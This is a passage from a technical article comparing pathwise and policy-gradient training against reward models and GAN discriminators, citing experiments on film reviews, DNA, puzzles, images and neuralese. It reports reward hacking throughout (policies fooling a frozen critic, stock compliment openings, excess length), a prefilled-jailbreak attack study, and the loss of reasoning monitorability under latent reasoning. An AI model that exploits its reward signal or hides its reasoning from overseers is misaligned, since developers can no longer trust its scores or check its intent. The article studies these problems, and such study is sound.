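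Although the score is now exact, the gradient is not, because it uses the reward model's slope at the real token, while the policy can only switch between whole tokens. In the example, the exact derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of "Yes" is 0.72. At a temperature of 1, the straight-through estimate averages 0.49 with the straight-line reward model and 0.25 with the curved one, even though both give the same scores to all real text. A third curve through the same two scores, with a slope of 10 at "No" and −10 at "Yes", would give an average of −0.25, which would train the policy towards the worse answer no matter how many samples were used.

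Lowering the temperature of a Gumbel-softmax reduces the bias but raises the variance. At a temperature near zero, the soft token hardly changes for most draws and changes sharply for the few where two tokens are almost tied. Nel therefore suggests starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training.

### Memory, vocabulary and tools

With a policy gradient, the software can generate a completion without storing the intermediate results, then process all its tokens in parallel for the update. With a relaxation, the gradient passes through every generation step, so the software has to store or recompute the internal values of each step and of the reward model. It also needs a weight for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Nel reduced memory use by keeping only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and recomputing internal values during the backward pass. With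 continuations of at most 64 tokens, training still took about two hours on one A100 processor, compared with one hour for REINFORCE and an hour and a half for PPO. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so the extra memory and training time matter much more for them.

The reward model also needs the same vocabulary as the policy. If the two tokenize text differently, software can convert an ordinary completion by decoding it to text and tokenizing it again, but it can't decode a blend of 62% "Yes" and 38% "No" to text. This rules out many pairings of a policy and a reward model from different model families.

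Relaxing the sampling step doesn't let gradients pass through tools or users. A straight-through estimator can give a Python interpreter a real program to run, but the interpreter returns no gradient. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict would need a second relaxation for the explanation, which would add its own bias and use more memory.

### A test on film reviews

Nel tested the method on IMDB film reviews. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the first sentence or two of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. The reward model used the same architecture, with its main layers frozen and a small classifier on top trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. It classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Each method was run for 250 training steps, with 16 prompts per step.

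| Method | Score on test prompts | Best validation score | Reported gradient "variance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.654 | 0.050 |
| Gumbel-softmax alone | 0.590 | 0.587 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | 0.573 | not given |

Without straight-through, gradients exploded, with norms sometimes above 200. The temperature may have contributed. The schedule was meant to lower it from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, so after 250 steps it had only fallen to about 1.8. Soft tokens are still heavily blended at that temperature, and the policy was training on inputs very unlike the text it had to write in the test.

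All these scores come from the reward model that the policy trained against. Nel didn't have people or a second model judge the continuations, so any reward hacking would have gone undetected. A policy that filled every continuation with empty praise could have scored very well.

The straight-through policy reached a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the starting model, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. All the methods were supposed to maximise the score minus 0.1 times this divergence. If the reported divergence is the one in that formula, the penalty for the straight-through policy was about 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than its score, and REINFORCE did better on the penalised objective.

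The gradient figures are also hard to interpret. The table of results calls them variances, but the text calls them standard deviations and says that straight-through's is more than 14 times lower. If they are standard deviations, the variance is about 200 times lower. Either way, a gradient estimate can have a small spread because the gradient is small, so the spread needs to be compared with the average gradient. Nel also sketches a proof that the relaxed gradient never has a higher variance than REINFORCE if the reward function is reasonably regular. But the earlier example of $\cos 5x$, a smooth reward, shows that this doesn't hold for pathwise gradients in general.

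The experiment shows that the straight-through gradient can quickly raise a reward model's score on one short, simple task, but not that the method is better than a well-tuned policy gradient. For example, REINFORCE used a moving-average baseline, and the experiment didn't include RLOO or GRPO.

### DNA sequences

A comparison on DNA gave the opposite result. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* introduced DRAKES, which uses the Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate a reward through the whole generation process of a diffusion model for discrete sequences. Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained the same pretrained model with a policy gradient method called SEPO. The task was to design 200-letter DNA sequences that strongly increase gene activity in a line of liver cells. A held-out scorer, separate from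 the training reward, predicted the activity. The table also shows how closely the frequencies of three-letter sequences matched those in natural DNA.

| Method | Predicted activity (median) | Correlation with natural three-letter frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-softmax (DRAKES) | 5.61 | 0.887 |
| DRAKES without a KL penalty | 6.44 | 0.307 |
| Policy gradient (SEPO) | 7.55 | 0.500 |

SEPO, the policy gradient method, reached higher activity than DRAKES with the penalty, but its sequences looked less natural. A weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the difference, because DRAKES without any penalty did worse than SEPO on both measures. However, the methods differ in more than how they compute the gradient, and the result may not carry over to language models, whose vocabularies are much larger than four letters.

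### A language model that generates embeddings

Another option is to change the language model so that most of the path is differentiable. ELF, released in 2026, starts with random noise at every position in the text, gradually denoises it into token embeddings, and converts these into tokens only at the end. Han, Hu and Liu trained this kind of model with a method called CFRL in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026).

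The path still breaks at the final conversion to tokens, and in their experiments the scorer was a program that checks answers, which has no gradient either. Han and colleagues bridged both gaps with a critic, a network that takes the partly denoised embeddings and predicts the probability that the finished answer will pass the check. Each round of training has two parts:

1. The model denoises up to a point in the middle of the process without storing gradients. It then takes one more denoising step, and the critic's prediction is backpropagated through that step to update the model.
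2. The updated model generates complete answers, the program checks them, and the critic's final layers learn from the results.

The best version of the critic makes a separate prediction at each token position as well as one for the whole answer, which gives each position a more direct signal. The table shows the accuracy of a 105-million-parameter model on four kinds of puzzle. Countdown and Game24 require combining numbers to reach a target, and Knights and Knaves requires working out who is lying.

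| Training | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 42.8% | 64.0% | 68.2% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient | 42.6% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 47.4% |
| Critic with one prediction | 47.4% | 64.1% | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Critic with a prediction per position | 49.7% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 58.2% |

To find out why the policy gradient did so poorly, Han and colleagues randomly split a set of rollouts from the supervised Game24 model in half. If a gradient estimate contains a usable signal, the average gradients of the two halves should point in similar directions. With the pathwise gradient, they did with 256 or more rollouts. With the policy gradient, they were no more similar than noise, even with 2,048 rollouts. A single update along the pathwise gradient raised accuracy by about 4 points, while one along the policy gradient had no clear effect.

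The weakness of policy gradients here doesn't necessarily extend to ordinary language models. With GPT-2, which generates tokens one at a time, the policy gradient was distinguishable from noise at 1,024 rollouts. After training with policy gradients, GPT-2 beat the best version of the continuous model on Countdown (60.9%) and Knights and Knaves (92.8%), but it did worse on Game24 and learned almost nothing about Sudoku. The continuous model's policy gradient is unusually noisy because it relies on a single pass or fail result to judge random noise in every dimension of every embedding.

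The experiments also produced a clear case of a model exploiting a differentiable scorer. At the start of training, the critic's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the actual results. When Han and colleagues stopped updating the critic, the predicted chance of success rose almost to certainty while actual success fell to zero. Accuracy on Game24 peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%, compared with 57.5% when the critic kept learning. The program could supply correct labels for each update. If a reward model replaced the program, the critic would learn to predict the reward model's scores, including its mistakes. Han and colleagues haven't tested learned rewards.

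### Image generators, where the path already exists

An image is made of continuous values, so a neural reward model's gradient can flow directly into the generator. Diffusion models create an image by removing noise over a series of steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 by backpropagating through those steps. It compared this method, DRaFT, with DDPO, which treats each denoising step as an action and applies a policy gradient.

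On prompts that named 45 common animals, DRaFT raised the score of an aesthetic-quality model more than 200 times faster than DDPO. This is the strongest evidence that a reward model's gradient holds a lot of useful information that policy gradients don't use. But the result comes from image generation, where small changes to the output are always possible and the reward model's gradient describines images that the generator can produce.

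Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps was a poor choice. Clark and colleagues also trained against HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images, and varied how many steps the gradient passed through.

| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score after training |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.270 |
| Last step only | 0.347 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
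| All 50 | 0.303 |

The full gradient's size exploded as it passed through more steps. Limiting its size helped, but in this case a deliberately incomplete gradient still worked better, even though the full gradient is the exact derivative for each sample.

Backpropagation through a long chain multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so the effect of a small change can grow very large. If each step magnifies small changes by 10%, fifty steps magnify them about 117 times. At 30% per step, the factor is about 500,000. The exact gradient then describes how the score responds to a tiny change in the parameters, but it may not predict the effect of the larger change that an update makes. A policy gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply derivatives across steps, although long sequences add variance to it.

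Pathwise gradients also work poorly when the reward has a sharp threshold. Suppose the output $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward is $\sigma(100x)$, a smoothed pass-or-fail test that rises from almost 0 to almost 1 in a narrow range around $x = 0$. The true gradient with respect to the mean is about 0.4. The pathwise estimate is nearly zero for most draws and as high as 25 for a few, so its variance is about 6.5. The score-function estimate with a baseline of 0.5 has a variance of about 0.09. If the threshold were perfectly sharp, the pathwise estimate would be zero for every draw. A pathwise gradient is therefore a poor choice when a small change in the output can decide whether an answer is right, as is common in mathematics and code.

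### Reward hacking in images

Clark and colleagues reported that training improved the images at first, but then made the generator produce very similar, high-scoring ones. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic model's units during training didn't prevent this, and adding a reward for variety made the images overly stylised. A generator trained on human preferences sometimes drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward favoured images that are hard to compress, over-optimisation gave an octopus more than eight arms.

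Training on a second reward model gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement was general. Training on HPSv2 with the gradient from the last step raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077. Training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018. Some of this difference comes not from overfitting but from the two models having learned from different data and rewarding different styles. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the weight changes after training limited overfitting better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

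None of this shows that reward gradients cause more hacking than policy gradients at the same level of reward. DRaFT reaches high scores much sooner, so it also sooner reaches the point where the reward model fails. Han and colleagues list Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO among the later methods that apply policy gradients to image generators, and *Pref-GRPO* described reward hacking with policy gradients as well.

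### Using the gradient to divide up credit

The reward model's gradient can also be useful without passing through the sampling step. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's gradient only to decide how much of the reward each token should get, and then trains the policy with GRPO.

The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. It receives a question, an answer and a criterion, and outputs "True" or "False" without an explanation. One backward pass gives the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to the embedding of each token in the answer. The dot product of each token's gradient and embedding is a rough estimate of how much the token contributed to the verdict. A softmax turns these estimates into shares of the reward.

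For example, if three tokens have contributions of 2, 1 and 0 and the reward is 1, their shares of the reward at a softmax temperature of 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's return is its own share plus those of all later tokens, so the three returns are 1.00, 0.33 and 0.09. GRPO then normalises these returns across all the tokens in the group.

Leaving out earlier tokens' shares of the reward is normally harmless, because a token can't affect a reward that came before it. Here, a token can affect earlier tokens' shares, since the judge computes every share from the complete answer. The update is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the judge's score, and the method has to be evaluated by its results.

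Zhang and colleagues tested the method on medical and scientific questions, using larger models from outside the training process as graders. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with written grading criteria, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.5 before training, 47.8 after ordinary GRPO and 51.1 with the new method. On two medical datasets, the method needed 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer steps to match ordinary GRPO. It didn't beat RuscaRL, a stronger baseline that uses the grading criteria to guide exploration, in every comparison.

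The paper's comparison of ways to turn gradients into shares is less convincing than it seems. It reports that even simple measures of gradient size beat ordinary GRPO, but the scores it lists for GRPO are identical to those of the untrained model in the main results. In the main results, GRPO scored 39.5 on HealthBench, which is higher than the simple measures (38.7 and 38.0) and lower than the full method (44.5). So the benefit on HealthBench seems to depend on the direction of the gradient as well as its size.

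### Steering the policy as it writes

The gradient can also guide a policy whose parameters stay fixed. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, developed GGRO, which intervenes when the policy's next-token probabilities have high entropy. At those points, it uses the reward model's gradient to choose a token, inserts it, and lets the policy continue until the entropy is high again. It repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest score.

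The largest effect was on safety. Lin and Zhang gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and the beginning of a compliant answer, which makes the model more likely to continue. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time normally, 34.3% when the reward model chose the best of 64 complete answers, and 26.2% with GGRO. Choosing between segments in the same way but without the gradient gave 38.0%, so the gradient helped. On a smaller model with a weaker reward model, the attack's success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

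They also looked for reward hacking on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. When they picked the highest-reward answer from a growing number of complete answers, its reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. With GGRO, accuracy rose steadily and the reward levelled off. The difference may be because GGRO chose between at most eight versions of a short segment, whereas the other method chose between up to 48 complete answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that following the gradient is safer. The same gradient can also be used to search for exploits deliberately.

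### Backpropagating through latent reasoning

Most reasoning models generate their reasoning as text, by sampling tokens. In latent reasoning, also called neuralese, a model instead feeds its internal vectors back into itself and produces text only for the final answer. These vectors are continuous, so a gradient can pass through the whole chain of reasoning.

In 2026, participants in online discussions about AI safety disagreed over whether latent reasoning would make training safer. Supporters argued that it could remove the need for a reward model on tasks that are hard to grade, such as writing a good joke. Developers usually train a reward model for these tasks, and the policy can learn to exploit its errors. With latent reasoning, developers could instead collect good answers and train the policy to predict them, backpropagating through the reasoning that came before. Agents that use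 tools would still need reinforcement learning, but only for their actions and not for each step of thought.

Critics replied that text reasoning can be trained on the same objective. Let $z$ be a sampled chain of reasoning and $y^*$ a known good answer. The reward for $z$ can be the probability $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$. Its average over sampled chains is the model's overall probability of answering $y^*$, so policy gradients can raise this probability without a reward model. The reward depends on $\theta$, so ordinary backpropagation also trains the model to give $y^*$ after $z$, as in *REAL*. If the objective is the same, any difference in safety must come from the optimiser's bias, meaning which of the many solutions it tends to find. The critics pointed out that the original argument gave no reason to think backpropagation finds safer ones.

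The defence was that the difference is practical. A policy gradient gets only one number for each chain of reasoning, so it might need too many samples, and developers would then go back to reward models. Some critics doubted this because backpropagation saves computation but not necessarily data. Nobody in the discussion had an experiment to settle it. Results from image generators suggest that the gain in efficiency could be large, but also that gradients may explode over long chains. Deciding when to stop thinking is another discrete choice, although a model could output a probability of stopping and weight the possible outcomes by it.

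The critics are right about the objective, but the two kinds of model differ in more than their optimiser. *What is neuralese?* argues that reasoning in ordinary language has an accidental safety benefit, since people and weaker but more trusted models can check it for signs of harmful intent. Latent reasoning would lose this benefit whichever method trained it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* adds two practical obstacles to latent reasoning: recurrent models are less efficient to train because less of the work can run in parallel, and companies find readable reasoning commercially valuable.

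## How this differs from training a generator against a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also trains one network to raise the score it gets from another. Its generator produces samples, such as images, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones in a dataset. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method. It differs from training against a reward model in how the gradient reaches the generator, whether the scoring network keeps learning, and what the score measures.

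### Two losses and alternating updates

The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that a sample came from the dataset. Its loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes:

$$\text{discriminator loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

If the discriminator gives a real image a probability of 0.9 and a generated one 0.2, the loss for this pair is 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.33. In the simplest version, the generator's loss is the negative of the discriminator's. Only the second term depends on the generator, so it learns to minimise $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$.

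Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator takes one or more gradient steps on a batch of real and generated samples, and then the generator takes a step while the discriminator stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per generator step.

A generator trained to minimise $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ learns slowly at first, when its samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Suppose the discriminator gives a sample a 0.01 probability of being real. It computes this probability by applying the sigmoid function to a single number, the logit, and $\log(1 - D)$ changes at a rate of only 0.01 as the logit rises. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ in practice, which changes at a rate of 0.99. Both objectives have the same equilibrium, but the second gives a strong gradient when the samples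 are poor.

### Why the update for images is not a policy gradient

People sometimes describe GAN training as a policy gradient with a learned reward. For images this is wrong, because the generator's gradient comes from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta \log D(G_\theta(z)) = \nabla_x \log D(x)\Big|_{x = G_\theta(z)} \cdot \nabla_\theta\, G_\theta(z)$$

The first factor is how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the second is how each pixel depends on the generator's parameters. This is a pathwise gradient. A policy gradient would use the discriminator's output but not its slope, so it can be much noisier, as in the earlier example with a normal distribution.

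Some of the confusion comes from terminology. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) compares GANs with reinforcement learning methods in which a policy learns from a critic, a network that predicts reward. One of the methods closest to GANs is called the deterministic policy gradient. Despite its name, it differentiates the critic's prediction with respect to the action, so it is pathwise, as GAN training is.

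Pfau and Vinyals also describe a GAN as an unusual reinforcement learning problem. The environment randomly shows the discriminator either a real image or a generated one, and the reward is 1 if the image is real and 0 if it isn't. The generator can't affect how often a real image is shown, so every generator earns 0.5 on average and the gradient of the true reward is always zero. The generator instead follows the gradient of the discriminator's predicted reward, and the discriminator then learns to lower its prediction for whatever the generator now produces.

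Sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable, whether a discriminator or a reward model scores the text. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that this rules out standard backpropagation for GANs with discrete outputs. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a policy gradient, with the discriminator's probability that the finished text was real as the reward. It estimated the value of each token by completing the text several times from that point and averaging the discriminator's outputs.

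A policy gradient can also be necessary when the outputs are continuous. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a policy to imitate an expert, for example in making a simulated humanoid walk. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the policy's. GAIL treats the physics simulator that determines the result of each action as an unknown environment, so it trains the policy with TRPO, a policy gradient method that preceded PPO. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of expert data tested, while supervised imitation never got above 60% of the expert's performance. But GAIL needed about as much interaction with the simulator as it had taken to train the expert on the true reward.

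### Three choices that don't depend on each other

The route of the gradient and the updating of the scorer are separate choices, and all four combinations exist:

| | Scorer keeps learning | Scorer stays frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pathwise gradient | Image GANs | DRaFT, which trains an image generator against a fixed model of aesthetic quality or preference |
| Policy gradient | SeqGAN, GAIL | Standard training from human feedback |

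In these examples, the scorers that keep learning measure resemblance to reference data, and the frozen ones mostly measure what people prefer. One practical reason is that a discriminator's training samples can be labelled automatically, according to whether the generator produced them, whereas updating a preference model properly takes new judgements. A discriminator also goes out of date quickly, because it learns to recognise the generator's current output.

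Updating the scorer during training doesn't determine what it measures. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues kept updating their preference model while their game-playing agents trained. The critic that Han and colleagues used with a continuous language model also kept learning, and it predicted whether answers were correct.

### What each kind of training aims at

To see where training against a discriminator leads, write $p(y)$ for the probability of a completion in the reference data and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the policy. The discriminator's loss for that completion is

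$$-p(y)\log D(y) - \pi(y)\log\big(1 - D(y)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $p/D = \pi/(1-D)$, so the ideal discriminator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

A completion with a probability of 0.5 in the data and 0.1 under the policy gets 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log \frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \log p(y) - \log \pi(y)$$

The left-hand side is the discriminator's logit, which is positive for completions that the policy produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) uses this logit as the generator's reward, which amounts to adding the two versions of the generator's loss.

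The average of this reward over the policy's own completions is the negative of the KL divergence of the policy from the data. This average is at most zero, and equals zero only when the policy matches the data exactly. The discriminator then gives every completion a probability of 1/2, so every reward is zero and the training signal disappears.

Training against a frozen reward model has no such resting point. The earlier policy gives completions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We assume their probabilities in the reference data are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The frozen reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, as before. The table shows the exact gradient for each logit at three stages of training.

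| Policy's probabilities for A, B, C | Gradient with an ideal, updated discriminator | Gradient with the frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.360, +0.149, +0.211 | −0.102, +0.039, +0.063 |
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | −0.054, +0.003, +0.051 | −0.113, −0.045, +0.158 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 (same as the data) | 0, 0, 0 | −0.098, −0.057, +0.155 |

The discriminator's signal fades as the policy approaches the data, but training against the frozen reward model keeps raising the probability of C until the policy produces almost nothing else, and the average score rises from 0.37 towards 1.0. A KL penalty would stop this earlier, but at a point that depends on the reference policy and the penalty's strength. A real policy can also produce far more than three completions, so its score can keep rising as it finds ones that the reward model rates even higher.

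The resting point exists only because the discriminator keeps learning. If we froze the ideal discriminator from the first row of the table, the rewards for A, B and C would stay at −1.10, 0 and 1.61. When the policy reached the data's probabilities, the gradient for C's logit would still be +0.51, so the policy would move past them and end up producing only C. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long without an update to the discriminator can likewise map many noise inputs to the same output.

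Updating a preference model doesn't make training settle once the language model's answers match the reference data, because people may prefer an answer better than anything in that data.

### Different rewards from the same discriminator

The ratio of a sample's probability under the data to its probability under the generator can be computed from the ideal discriminator's output, and training the generator on different functions of this ratio gives it different goals. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with the original loss, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is also smallest when the generator matches the data.

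Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) provably converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. Real networks meet neither condition. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that training a GAN means finding the equilibrium of a game, which is harder than minimising a single loss.

If the reward is $D/(1-D)$ without the logarithm, an ideal discriminator gives $p(y)/\pi(y)$, and the policy gradient becomes

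$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of maximum likelihood, the standard supervised objective, which raises the probability of the text in the dataset. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) use this result in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* to argue that supervised training is a special case of the policy gradient used in text GANs. In the example, the gradients for A, B and C start at −0.4, 0 and +0.4, which are the data's probabilities minus the policy's. With this reward, training against a perfect discriminator would therefore only reproduce supervised training less efficiently.

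The choice between maximum likelihood and the logit reward matters when the model is too simple to match the data exactly. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to anything in the data, so a limited model spreads its probability widely and produces some unrealistic samples. The logit reward instead penalises samples that are rare in the data. Finn and colleagues explain that this leads a limited model to produce realistic samples but leave out some of the data's variety. They thought this could make adversarial training worthwhile even for models whose probabilities are easy to compute, such as language models.

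### Why text GANs lost to maximum likelihood

Researchers also tried GANs on text to avoid exposure bias, a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it generates text. In supervised training, the model always predicts the next token from real text, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own output. An early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training data. Many researchers blamed this mismatch for the poor quality of generated text. A GAN avoids it because the generator trains on its own samples.

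Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN beat supervised training on synthetic data, poems, political speeches and music. Many variants followed. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) used soft tokens to let the discriminator's gradient through. *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) described its approach as reinforcement learning with a moving reward signal and introduced an objective with less variance. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) used the discriminator to weight each sample, which also gives a policy gradient.

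*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the apparent gains came largely from how researchers had measured success. Most papers had measured sample quality but not variety, so a model that kept repeating one good sentence could get a perfect score. Lowering a supervised model's sampling temperature also trades variety for quality, because it makes likely tokens even more likely.

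They demonstrated this on SeqGAN's synthetic task. A small, randomly initialised network generates the training data, so it can also compute the exact probability of each model's samples. The table gives the samples' average negative log-probability under this network. Lower values mean better quality.

| Model | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
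| IRL, the best adversarial result listed | 6.91 |
| Supervised, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Supervised, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Supervised, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At a temperature of 0.001, the supervised model produces the same text almost every time, so its winning score is a sign that the measure is bad. Caccia and colleagues compared the models across a range of temperatures, measuring quality and variety. The supervised model beat every GAN trained with policy gradients at every level of variety, on both synthetic data and news text. The comparison favored the GANs, since the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings for their own GAN and only a sixth as many for the supervised model. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found that maximum likelihood did best on measures that combine quality and variety.

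Exposure bias turned out to be a smaller problem than the difficulty of training a GAN on text. Supervised training provides an exact gradient for every token in the dataset. A text GAN has to use either a noisy policy gradient or a biased relaxation, and its reward keeps changing. Early in training, the discriminator can easily reject every sample, so the rewards are nearly equal and the policy gradient almost vanishes.

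Most text GANs therefore started with supervised training and did only a little adversarial training afterwards. In Caccia and colleagues' hyperparameter search, the best GANs had the lowest learning rates and a lot of supervised pretraining, which suggests they did well by staying close to the supervised model. Output variety also dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began.

The strongest attempt to do without pretraining was ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues. Its discriminator scores the text after every token instead of only at the end, so a sentence that starts well gets some reward even if it ends badly. Very large batches, which reduced the noise in the gradient, helped the most. The researchers also regularised the discriminator to keep it from memorising the training data, and subtracted a moving average of the rewards as a baseline. Training was stable,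 with no collapse in 50 repeated runs.

ScratchGAN came close to supervised training on several measures and was slightly better on one that compares the overall meaning of generated and real sentences. But its perplexity on news sentences was 154, compared with 42 for the supervised model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. This measure favours supervised training, which optimises it directly, but the gap is large. The sentences were at most 50 words long and used a vocabulary of only 5,700 words.

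For a language model, then, adversarial training was a harder way to reach a goal that supervised training could already optimize directly. That alternative was less available for image GANs, because their generators can't easily compute the probability of an image. Relaxed GANs are still used for discrete data with few possible values. For example, *Deep Generative Models for Discrete Genotype Simulation* (2025) uses a Gumbel-softmax layer to generate genetic data in which each position is 0, 1 or 2.

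### Adversarial training of pretrained models

Pretrained language models remove the problem of starting from random text. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a discriminator instead of a reward model to fine-tune GPT-2 and two 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia models. The discriminator, also a language model, learned to tell expert answers from the policy's answers and kept learning as the policy improved.

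When the researchers trained GPT-2 to answer questions about a passage, it learned to write shorter answers, like those in the dataset, but they made less sense than before. The discriminator measures resemblance to the dataset, and length is an easy feature to match. With the Pythia models, the researchers report better results than with an off-the-shelf reward model, but they tested only 30 prompts and did little tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about the gradient. Its text describes REINFORCE and PPO, but its list of training steps has the loss backpropagating through the discriminator into the generator, which isn't possible with sampled tokens without a relaxation.

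Work since 2025 on scorers that keep learning also starts from pretrained models, so the failure of early text GANs to learn from scratch is weak evidence about whether this newer work will succeed.

### Is training from feedback "just a GAN"?

A reader of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, asked how reinforcement learning from AI feedback differs from a GAN. The reader argued that both train a generative model to produce samples that a scorer will rate as if they came from a dataset of approved samples. The reader suggested that the only difference might be that a GAN updates the discriminator along with the generator.

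Training against a learned reward model has the same overall structure as training a GAN. Both methods train a generative network on the output of another network, which only approximates what the developers want, so the generator can learn to exploit its errors. SeqGAN and ScratchGAN are even more similar to reward-model training, since they train a language model with the same score-function gradient that PPO, RLOO and GRPO build on. Paul Christiano co-wrote both the 2016 paper on GANs and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, and the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

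A reward model learns which of two completions a person or an AI model preferred, rather than learning to recognise approved samples. Language models often wrote both completions, so an answer can score higher than anything a person wrote. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, people usually preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones. A discriminator trained on those human summaries would have learned to treat any consistent improvement on them as a sign that a summary was generated, and would have pushed the policy back towards them.

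Updating the scorer during training also strongly affects reward hacking. Suppose a policy's score rises when it opens every answer with a compliment. A discriminator's next update includes these answers, labelled as generated. If answers in the reference data rarely start with compliments, the discriminator learns to score such openings lower, and the exploit stops working. The policy may then find another exploit, and this cycle can continue without the two networks converging. A frozen reward model keeps giving the compliment the same undeserved credit, so training does not discourage it.

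## Over-optimisation of a frozen reward model and the KL penalty

When a policy trains against a frozen reward model, its score usually keeps rising, but the quality of its answers often peaks and then declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward.

Over-optimisation happens partly because an answer is more likely to get a high score if the reward model overrates it. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, it will score about 4.6 above average, but only about 2.3 of that will be quality and the rest will be error. Policy gradients favour overrated answers in the same way, since they raise the probability of answers that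 score well.

Selection of this kind makes the score misleading but doesn't make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent, normally distributed errors, expected quality rises in proportion to the score, which in the example means half a point of quality for every point of score. The true reward can fall only if the errors depend on what the policy writes.

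Reward model scores usually keep rising after the policy's answers stop improving, because the reward model learned from comparisons of answers that an earlier policy wrote. Training moves the policy towards text that was rare or absent in that data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the data, the reward model learns to reward length. The policy may then write answers far longer than any in the data, and their scores keep rising even though the extra length no longer helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same account of why optimisation eventually favours superficial features over quality.

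### Measuring over-optimisation with a gold model

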